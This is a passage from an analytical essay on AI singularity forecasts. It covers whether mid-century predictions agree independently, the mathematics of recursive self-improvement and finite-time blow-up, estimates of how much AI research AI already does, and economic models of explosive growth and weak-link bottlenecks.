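Forecast dates could stay the same because forecasters have real information about when the change will come, or because they are anchoring, which means letting a number they have already heard pull their own estimate towards it. Kurzweil seems to have anchored on his own earlier forecast, since he kept 2045 after reducing the predicted gain in intelligence from a billionfold to a millionfold. There is less evidence that other forecasters are anchoring. A survey could test for it by asking people which published dates they know and checking whether those who have heard of 2045 give answers closer to it.

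Selection probably matters more. The sources behind the mid-century dates also contain many other dates that people rarely repeat, such as 2078 from Johansen and Sornette's simple population curve, 2090 from Cotra's conservative assumptions and 2116 from Grace's question about occupations. Something similar happened with predictions made before 1980. The ones people remember were mostly too early, but a 1970s survey of computer scientists, which covered about ten times as many people as made those predictions, found that most did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

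The remaining explanation is that the forecasts give similar years for different events. Armstrong and Sotala's data had this problem. To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each to one year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. If someone had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. He considered this fair because the two kinds were about equally common, but it means that some of the predictions that cluster together are about different kinds of AI.

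The mid-century forecasts differ even more in what they predict. Kurzweil's 2045 is for a merger of humans and AI, Roodman's 2047 is for infinite economic output, and Grace's 2047 is for machines that outdo people at every task. Much of the agreement disappears when we compare dates for roughly the same event. For human-level AI, Kurzweil says 2029, Moravec said about 2040, and Grace's respondents said 2047, 18 years later than Kurzweil.

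### Has the cluster survived?

By late 2026 the forecasts had split into those that follow AI news and those that don't.

| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grace's surveys, every task | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
| Cotra, transformative AI | 2050 (in 2020) | 2040 (in 2022) |
| Metaculus, general AI | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Roodman, infinite output | 2047 (in 2020) | 2047 (in 2026) |
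| Kurzweil, merger | 2045 (in 2005) | 2045 (in 2026) |

The Metaculus dates in the table come from Sarma and colleagues. The question concerns a single system that can, among other things, pass as human to a judge trying to expose it and assemble a car after seeing a demonstration. The Decoder reported that the forecast moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year. On an easier question, Metaculus users moved their date later, from 2032 to 2047, between 2020 and 2021 before bringing it forward again.

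Expert panels' forecasts have moved less. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive before 2100. With that included, the experts' answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-chance date falls between those years. The experts did raise their expectations of AI's impact. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

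The same panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR announced a result of just over three hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

Most errors like this one have been in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI researchers, the public and he himself had mostly expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, on the equations of fluid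 flow, in September 2026. The main exception was company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Todd's results come closest to measuring correlated errors directly. They cover short-term forecasts from a single period, so we can't use them to estimate r over decades. But groups with very different training made the same mistake. Todd explains his own by saying that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The same explanation applies to the other groups.

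### One report moves six forecasters

The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes regular forecasts, provides an unusually clear record of what changes forecasters' minds. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both cited METR's measurements and the performance of three new models. They also gave a little weight to repeated claims by researchers at AI companies that automated research was coming soon.

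In August the group added two methods to its original one, which extrapolated METR's trend in task length. One new method extrapolated the speed-up that programmers get from AI, and the other extrapolated AI companies' revenue. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they had given "basically the same answer, independently", and he became slightly more confident.

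This is a small-scale version of the mid-century question, and the methods were not very independent. They used different data to set the level of ability that AI needs, but the same model to calculate when AI would reach it. The same people also chose the inputs. Kokotajlo set one important figure, the doubling time of the programmers' speed-up, partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher. AI Futures Project acknowledged that the forecasters might have unconsciously favoured their existing views when choosing inputs, though they had tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

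Less than three months later, the forecasts changed together. METR had estimated that the AI developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All six authors now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will be better off with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They name METR's report as the biggest reason.

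We shouldn't fault forecasters for revising their forecasts, because good forecasters should respond to important news, including independent ones. But when several forecasts move because of the same report, we should count the report once. Sarma and colleagues treat the common shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and computing models as a stronger signal because they call these sources "independent". That seems too generous, since they also say that markets move quickly after major model releases, that only a few people build the computing models, and that companies' forecasts and investments reinforce each other. The shift is good evidence that AI has progressed faster than people expected, but we shouldn't count it as three separate confirmations of a new date.

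### How much should the agreement count?

For someone who already trusts one forecast based on computing trends, a second adds almost no evidence. A forecast based on the history of economic output adds more because it uses different data, but its method has already failed once, when it was used to forecast population.

If a single forecast is typically wrong by 20 years, averaging twelve independent ones would reduce the error to about six years. But these twelve are equivalent to only 2.1 independent forecasts, so the error is still about 14 years. Even that improvement assumes that all twelve forecasters were predicting the same event. The other forecasts add very little support to Kurzweil's 2045 because none of them gives a date for a merger of humans and machines.

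## Can self-improving AI grow towards infinity in finite time?

AI that helps build better AI almost certainly cannot become infinitely capable in reality, but in some equations it does so at a definite date, which is called a mathematical singularity. These equations are still useful because they show what it would take for AI progress to keep speeding up. In 2026, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier on evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research.

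### The feedback loop

Researchers now call Good's loop, in which each machine designs a better one, recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term to every stage of the process, from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. The usual equation for it is

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is some measure of AI's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures the strength of the feedback. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, and if r is below 1, it less than doubles it. At zero, AI's ability makes no difference to the speed at all.

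The equation implies that each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes two years.

| r | Years for the first four doublings | Infinite after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 | never |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | never |
| 1.1 | 2, 1.9, 1.7, 1.6 | 30 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 | 6.8 years |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |

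When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity in finite time, though at r = 1.01 this would take about 290 years.

The bottom row is an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, long before Chalmers used a similar one. AI takes over the work of speeding up the computers it runs on, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. The first four doublings are complete after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, and each covers half of the time left before year 4.

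The tenth doubling would take about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes. In those two minutes the AI would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture them and move itself onto them.

### Where does r come from?

Many recent models borrow from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In that theory, progress depends on the number of researchers, L, and on how much they have already discovered:

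dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

Here δ is a constant that measures how productive researchers are. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero because ideas get harder to find.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of its software, A, lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L then rises in proportion to A, and r becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.7, doubling the researchers makes progress about 62% faster. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency also makes the next one harder, which cuts the growth rate by about 24%. In this case r is 1.3, and the growth rate keeps rising because the first effect is larger. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

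Ord points out that this model describes an explosion of efficiency rather than intelligence, because the chips run more and more copies of a researcher that gets no cleverer. An AI could presumably also make itself cleverer, so he treats the model as something like a lower bound.

### Kurzweil's curve never reaches infinity

Since any r above 1 leads to infinity, it is tempting to conclude that all growth faster than exponential does. Ord shows that this depends on the form of the equation. Let the speed of improvement be any positive function of ability, f(A). The time needed to gain a small amount of ability, dA, is then dA/f(A), and the time needed to reach infinity is

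t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity.

If this total is finite, the curve reaches infinity at that date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

If dA/dt = kA log A, A grows double exponentially, which narrowly fails to reach infinity in finite time. The growth rate rises with the number of doublings so far, and the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of those fractions grows without limit, whereas Solomonoff's 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 2. If A starts at 2 and reaches 4 after two years, it will be 16 after four years, 256 after six and 65,536 after eight. After twenty years it will have 309 digits.

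Ord thinks A log A feedback could arise naturally, though it may look like a mathematical curiosity because slightly stronger feedback, such as A(log A)^1.01, would make A reach infinity in finite time. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one benefits a little from the others' ideas, in proportion to the logarithm of their number, then their combined output is proportional to A log A.

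After working this out, Ord discovered that Kurzweil had made the same argument in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. Kurzweil did the most to make the singularity famous, but he doesn't believe in a mathematical one. He preferred A log A because it avoids infinity, and he didn't see how a finite world could produce unlimited knowledge or computation.

This protects Kurzweil from the objection that nothing real can become infinite, but it also means that his double exponential, unlike a hyperbola, doesn't determine a date for the singularity. Someone has to choose how much computing counts as the singularity, and Kurzweil's 2045 depends on his choice of a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

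### What if improvement comes in steps?

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in steps. They train a model, use it to help develop the next one, then train that. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart also builds up in steps, but each takes about a tenth of a second, which is short enough to ignore. Many loops in AI development, however, take months or years.

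Growth in steps is much slower than continuous growth under the same rule. Suppose A starts at 1 and each year's step adds A² to it. Its values after each of the first five years are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If A grew continuously under the same rule, it would become infinite after one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. With a fixed generation time, A can never become infinite, because only a limited number of steps fit in before any date and each one adds a finite amount. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but can never fall below some minimum, even a minute.

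Ord proves that a stepwise loop reaches infinity in finite time only under two conditions. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, and A must eventually pass every limit if the loop keeps running. Extra growth in A can't compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly. Moravec found much the same threshold for computer speeds in 1999. There is no singularity if speed rises in proportion to the generation number, so that the hundredth generation is a hundred times as fast as the first, but there is one if speed rises with the square of that number.

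Whether a curve reaches infinity in finite time is a poor guide to how dramatic its growth will be in the years people care about, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first loop, the nth step takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The second loop reaches infinity after about 101 years, while the first never does. But if both start at 1, the second has only reached about 8.5 after a thousand steps, which take a little over seven years. By then, the first has passed any number whose digits would fit in a book.

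Published AI trends are mostly stated as doubling times, which can't be used in place of generation times. In the A² example, every step takes a year, so there is no singularity, even though A's doubling time shrinks towards zero and is down to about 34 days by the fifth step.

### What does Ord expect instead?

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing today's method of printing chips could take decades, and developing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, but it will soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stays the same. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concentrates on software because developers can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better chips have to wait for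 manufacturing and construction.

He sketches a likely course for the explosion. While people do the research, ability grows exponentially. As AI takes over, the loop gets shorter, and growth is faster than exponential. When the loop can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and finally levels off as ability approaches a limit.

If each loop doubles ability and takes twelve months, ability doubles every year. If AI shortens the loop to one month, ability rises 4,096-fold in a year. This assumes that every loop gives the same proportional gain, but Ord says other patterns are possible. If the gains shrank as quickly as the loops did, the steep phase might never come.

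The limit could be well below perfect intelligence, since improvements in chips, algorithms or training data might run out first. Ord doesn't think any of this makes the process safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Some measures of AI could really reach infinity. Engineers often measure how long a machine runs between failures. If an AI system became perfectly reliable at some kind of task, that time would be infinite, but its success rate would only have risen to 100%. Ord thinks METR's measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks AI can complete, works somewhat like this. It could go to infinity while AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

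### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude, the company's model, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate.

OpenAI published a different measure the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). It reported that by mid-August its researchers' AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the humans. People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

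The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster research can go, which programmers call Amdahl's law. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. At 90%, the speed-up would be tenfold. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit because people couldn't review code fast enough as Claude wrote more of it. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agents' work, partly because experiments need computing power.

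Estimates of how much AI raises researchers' productivity vary widely. METR (2026) cites self-reported gains of about four times from Anthropic and about two times from its own study, and recommends great caution with both. Anthropic also reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code. METR considers this hard to translate into research productivity, but Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that it implies a gain of more than two times for individual researchers.

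Nobody knows how much AI progress would speed up if researchers worked faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's estimate implies something like forty times. If progress rises as a power of research labour, as in Jones's model, λ is about 0.43 under Redwood's guess and 0.19 under Anthropic's estimate. If β were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, r would be about 1.13 with Redwood's number, enough to reach infinity in finite time, and 0.89 with Anthropic's, so progress would slow down.

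### Has OpenAI's progress sped up sevenfold?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". You do the same for every word or piece of a word in the test text, take the negative logarithm of each probability, and average the results.

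Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors report gave a date of 2050, now works at METR. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's results for pretraining loss on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after.

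The drop may be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. This fits the data quite well, since the loss had barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute, which might show how much of the improvement came simply from larger training runs.

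The timing is also evidence against AI feedback as the main cause of the break. The break came in February, when OpenAI's agents were still doing less work than its people. AI help with coding may have contributed, and feedback could explain some of the improvement since then, but the break can't have been started by agents doing most of the research.

Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes AI capable. Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and warned that loss doesn't measure the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as writing code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

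Even if loss falls seven times faster, AI isn't necessarily improving seven times faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

### Can the data reveal the shape of the curve?

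A mathematical singularity would require progress to keep accelerating, but most measurements so far look more like a one-time acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves, including a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability. Two straight lines with a break between them fitted three of the measures best, and a single straight line fitted the fourth best. The break came at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

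The blogger nostalgebraist looked at companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) and found that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which could mean that Anthropic adopted the same training methods as OpenAI a year later. But METR guesses that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026, so AI-led research can't explain a speed-up in late 2025, though more modest help from AI might.

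A growth rate that keeps rising doesn't prove that AI would become infinite in finite time. Suppose that a measure of AI grows at 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%, and the rate keeps rising by ten points a month. Under many economists' models, this would count as hyperbolic growth. But Ord shows that the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. After two years it would be about three trillion times its starting value, but it would never become infinite.

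Ord argues that the returns over any finite period can't show whether a singularity is coming, because that depends on how the curve behaves all the way up. A measured r above 1 is evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is evidence against it, but r could change later. It would also be hard to measure r accurately enough. An r of 1.05 leads to infinity in finite time, but over a few doublings it looks almost the same as an r of 0.95, which doesn't.

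In a 2020 example by Kendiukhov, human engineers improve AI exponentially for ten years until it matches them. AI then takes over its own development, and its ability reaches infinity in another 2.2 years. If its growth depends instead on the logarithm of its ability, it never reaches infinity. Both versions fit the first ten years equally well, so Kendiukhov suggested looking for acceleration before AI fully replaces the engineers, which is roughly what researchers are now trying to do.

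*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that almost all public evidence comes from what companies choose to release. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can only guess at those times. gw estimates from public remarks and the labels on OpenAI's chart that five or six months passed between two of OpenAI's recent pretrained models, and cites outside estimates of three to four months for a major training run. A loop that always took five months could not reach infinity in finite time. But it could run 24 times in a decade, and if each round doubled AI's ability, the total gain would be nearly 17-million-fold.

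## Would rapid AI progress make the whole economy grow explosively?

Rapid AI progress could make the economy grow explosively, but only if machines quickly take over almost every task production depends on, including physical work. As long as people must do some essential tasks, those tasks limit total output. By one standard calculation, free and unlimited software would make the economy only about 2% larger. "Singularity" here means explosive economic growth, though in some models output also becomes infinite at a finite date.

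### Why growth theory allows an explosion

Firms can use part of their output to make more machines but not more people. A bakery that keeps buying ovens without hiring bakers gets less and less extra bread from each new oven. So investment alone can't keep a normal economy growing for long. Lasting growth depends on new ideas, which also take people to produce.

If machines can do all the work, the limit disappears. Suppose $3 worth of machines produces $1 of output a year without workers, and the owners reinvest a quarter of it. Ignoring wear and tear, machines and output then both grow by about 8% a year for as long as owners keep reinvesting. If better technology lets the same machines produce twice as much, growth doubles to about 17%. In today's economy, a similar improvement would raise income once and leave the long-run growth rate unchanged.

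*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, describes two types of singularity that AI could cause. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. This happens if machines make all the goods while technology improves by a steady percentage each year. The growth rate is then roughly proportional to the level of technology, so output grows double exponentially. In the second, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This can happen if machines also do the research, because higher output pays for more machines, which produce more ideas and raise output further.

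Growth explodes if that second loop is strong enough. Suppose that doubling all the inputs to production, with technology unchanged, multiplies output by 2^b, and that doubling the inputs to research eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^q. Doubling everything then multiplies output by 2^(b + q). If b + q is above 1, output more than doubles and growth is hyperbolic. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take q to be about 0.32 from American data, which already allow for ideas getting harder to find. Growth then explodes if b is above 0.68, meaning that twice the inputs produce at least 60% more output. Two identical factories should produce about twice as much as one, so this condition is easy to meet if machines can replace people everywhere.

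AI workers could also multiply quickly without any improvement in technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI able to do one person's work would cost about $15,000 in computing, assuming that the brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations per second and that the AI's software is as efficient. An economy that invested 20% of its income, a share Western countries have often saved, would then grow by more than 30% a year. But with Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and by the same formula the economy would have to invest all of its income to reach 30% growth. At the pace Epoch AI measured, computing becomes ten times cheaper every five to six years, so an error of this size would only delay the explosion.

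A burst of automation could cause growth that counts as explosive even if it later returned to normal. If machines took over most work within eight years and output rose tenfold, growth would average about 33% a year over that period.

The effect on growth depends on which part of the economy AI automates. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic literature on full automation and found that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research alone might not, because people would still have to produce the goods, even if AI scientists kept inventing better tools.

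### Is an economic singularity approaching?

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for early signs of explosive growth in American statistics. In his model, firms produce with information capital, such as computers and software, and with everything else, which he treats as labour. Information capital improves very quickly. If the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is above one, firms rely more and more on the fast-improving input, and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below one, the slow-growing input takes a rising share of income, and improvements in computers eventually stop mattering.

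He ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improved by 10% a year. Growth looked ordinary for decades, then became extremely rapid after about 70 years. He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, and used the model to identify several things to check in real data.

| Test | Result | When growth might pass 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above one? | Unclear, since it is close to one | – |
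| Is productivity growth speeding up? | No, it peaked in the 1950s | – |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | around 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Is capital rising ever faster relative to output? | No, it has fallen slowly | – |
| Is information capital a growing share of all capital? | Yes | more than 100 years away |
| Is rapid productivity growth outside information technology going unmeasured? | No | – |

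Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. According to forum users in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a later version, Nordhaus (2021), also tests whether prices of capital goods were falling rapidly and whether wage growth was speeding up. Outside computers, capital prices were falling only slowly, and wage growth was slowing.

More recent figures for capital's share lead to much the same conclusion. In data for American private business that the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use, the share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when the share reaches about 80%. At this pace, that would happen around 2120.

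These tests are good evidence that computers had not started an explosion by the mid-2010s, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century. Nordhaus extended past trends in a straight line, but the curves in his own simulation bend sharply upwards, so applying the same method to its early decades would have predicted the explosion far too late. One of the forum's users also objects that he relies on a fairly small amount of recent data. Most importantly, an elasticity measured with spreadsheets and industrial robots might not apply to machines that can do whatever a person can. Nordhaus shows how abrupt the difference could be with the example of an aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot and going to none makes it infinite.

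### Can growth explode before automation is complete?

In the simplest models, growth explodes only if machines do everything, but in some newer ones it explodes with much less automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let companies run more AI. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector, which raises output further.

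Growth explodes if these loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. As a made-up example, suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6% improvement through software research, 0.3% through better chips and 0.2% through bigger research budgets. Each loop would fade out on its own, but together they produce a further 1.1% improvement, so each round is larger than the one before.

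In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. Simulated output becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough, but that is a large condition. By AI companies' own estimates, AI in autumn 2026 was also still some way short of doing all software research, which the simulation assumes from the start.

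Epoch AI's GATE model covers the path from today's economy to full automation. In it, investors choose how much to spend on AI, the spending buys chips and better algorithms, and these let AI perform more tasks. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks, and 30% a year once it can do 50% to 70%.

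They then added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much work AI can ever automate, and workers whose tasks disappear never move to other tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about the rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century, but it became explosive only near full automation.

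According to GATE, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of its output, but actual investment was much lower. The model also predicts 23% economic growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They aren't sure why investment is so much lower than in the model, but suggest that investors may see obstacles it omits. For instance, it doesn't separately model robots or the time firms need to adopt a technology. But it also leaves out general technological progress, which would make growth faster. They conclude that nobody should be very confident either way.

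Erdil and Besiroglu also examined nine objections to explosive growth. Regulation could slow AI down, but governments would probably have to coordinate worldwide and keep it up for a long time while AI became cheaper to build. Land and energy are hard to expand quickly, but people who raise this objection rarely calculate how much growth the shortage would still allow. Consumers might insist on human-made goods and services, though Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that this underestimates how flexible such an AI would be. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. That seems reasonable, because each objection is uncertain but any one of several could be enough to prevent explosive growth.

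### Why would free software add only 2%?

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal, called an O-ring. Better engines or computers could not have made up for the failed seal. Many economists think production works similarly. For example, a restaurant can't serve meals without clean plates, however good its chef is. They call tasks like washing the plates weak links.

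The effect is easy to derive when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. Divide the economy's tasks into those that AI makes free, with output M, and the rest, with output N. Total output Y is then given by

1/Y = a/M + b/N

where a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive market, the first group's share of income is s = aY/M, and the second group's is 1 − s = bY/N. If AI makes the first group free and unlimited, M goes to infinity and a/M disappears. That leaves 1/Y′ = b/N, where Y′ is the new output. Since b/N equals (1 − s)/Y, the result is

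Y′ = Y/(1 − s)

Amdahl's law applies to the whole economy as it does to an AI laboratory. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so making it free and unlimited would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. If the free tasks accounted for half of all income, output would double.

For any elasticity σ below one, the gain is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The table shows how many times larger the economy would become.

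| Share of income earned by the free tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were exactly one, making any task free would make total output infinite. Nobody thinks free spreadsheets would do this, so the elasticity is very probably below one.

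The formula understates the gain because it holds the output of all other tasks constant. If AI did all cognitive work, the accountants and programmers it replaced could look after children or repair roofs. If every worker and machine freed from the automated tasks moved to the remaining ones and was just as productive there, automating a third of the economy at an elasticity of 0.3 would raise output by nearly 80% instead of less than 20%. People don't retrain that easily, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between, and it would still be a one-time gain rather than explosive growth.

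### What does cheap computing show about weak links?

Computers are the best evidence that weak links matter. When something gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but total spending rises only if the quantity grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price of computing falls by 90% and customers buy five times as much, they spend half as much as before. In the United States, computers' share of private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s. It then fell to about 3% despite an enormous increase in computing power, which is what an elasticity below one implies.

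Nordhaus found a similar pattern in what Americans buy. Across 89 categories of consumption between 1929 and 2012, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. When productivity rises quickly in factories but hardly at all in hospitals, people end up spending more of their income on hospitals, and slow-improving services have a growing influence on total growth. This effect, named after the economist William Baumol, reduced growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year in Nordhaus's data. Six categories of digital goods and services gained share even as their prices fell.

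The figures for computers may also soon change, because spending on AI chips has soared even as computing has become cheaper. If this raises computers' share of income for many years, it will suggest that AI can replace other inputs in a way that earlier computers could not.

### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most detailed case for slow growth. Its model treats machines and people as perfect substitutes within each task, so a combine harvester can entirely replace workers who thresh grain by hand. The tasks themselves are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti justify this figure with the computer data and with estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which run from about 0.3 to 0.7. In their model, the elasticity between tasks has to be lower than the elasticity between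 capital and labour.

They first used the model to explain past growth, which required knowing how many tasks machines had taken over. No statistical agency records this, so they asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list essential tasks in several American industries and judge how far firms had automated each one in different decades. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

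Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Most productivity growth came from handing more tasks to these fast-improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened.

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research as well as production. The version of March 2026 has two scenarios.

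| | Past automation continues | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite by about 2060 |

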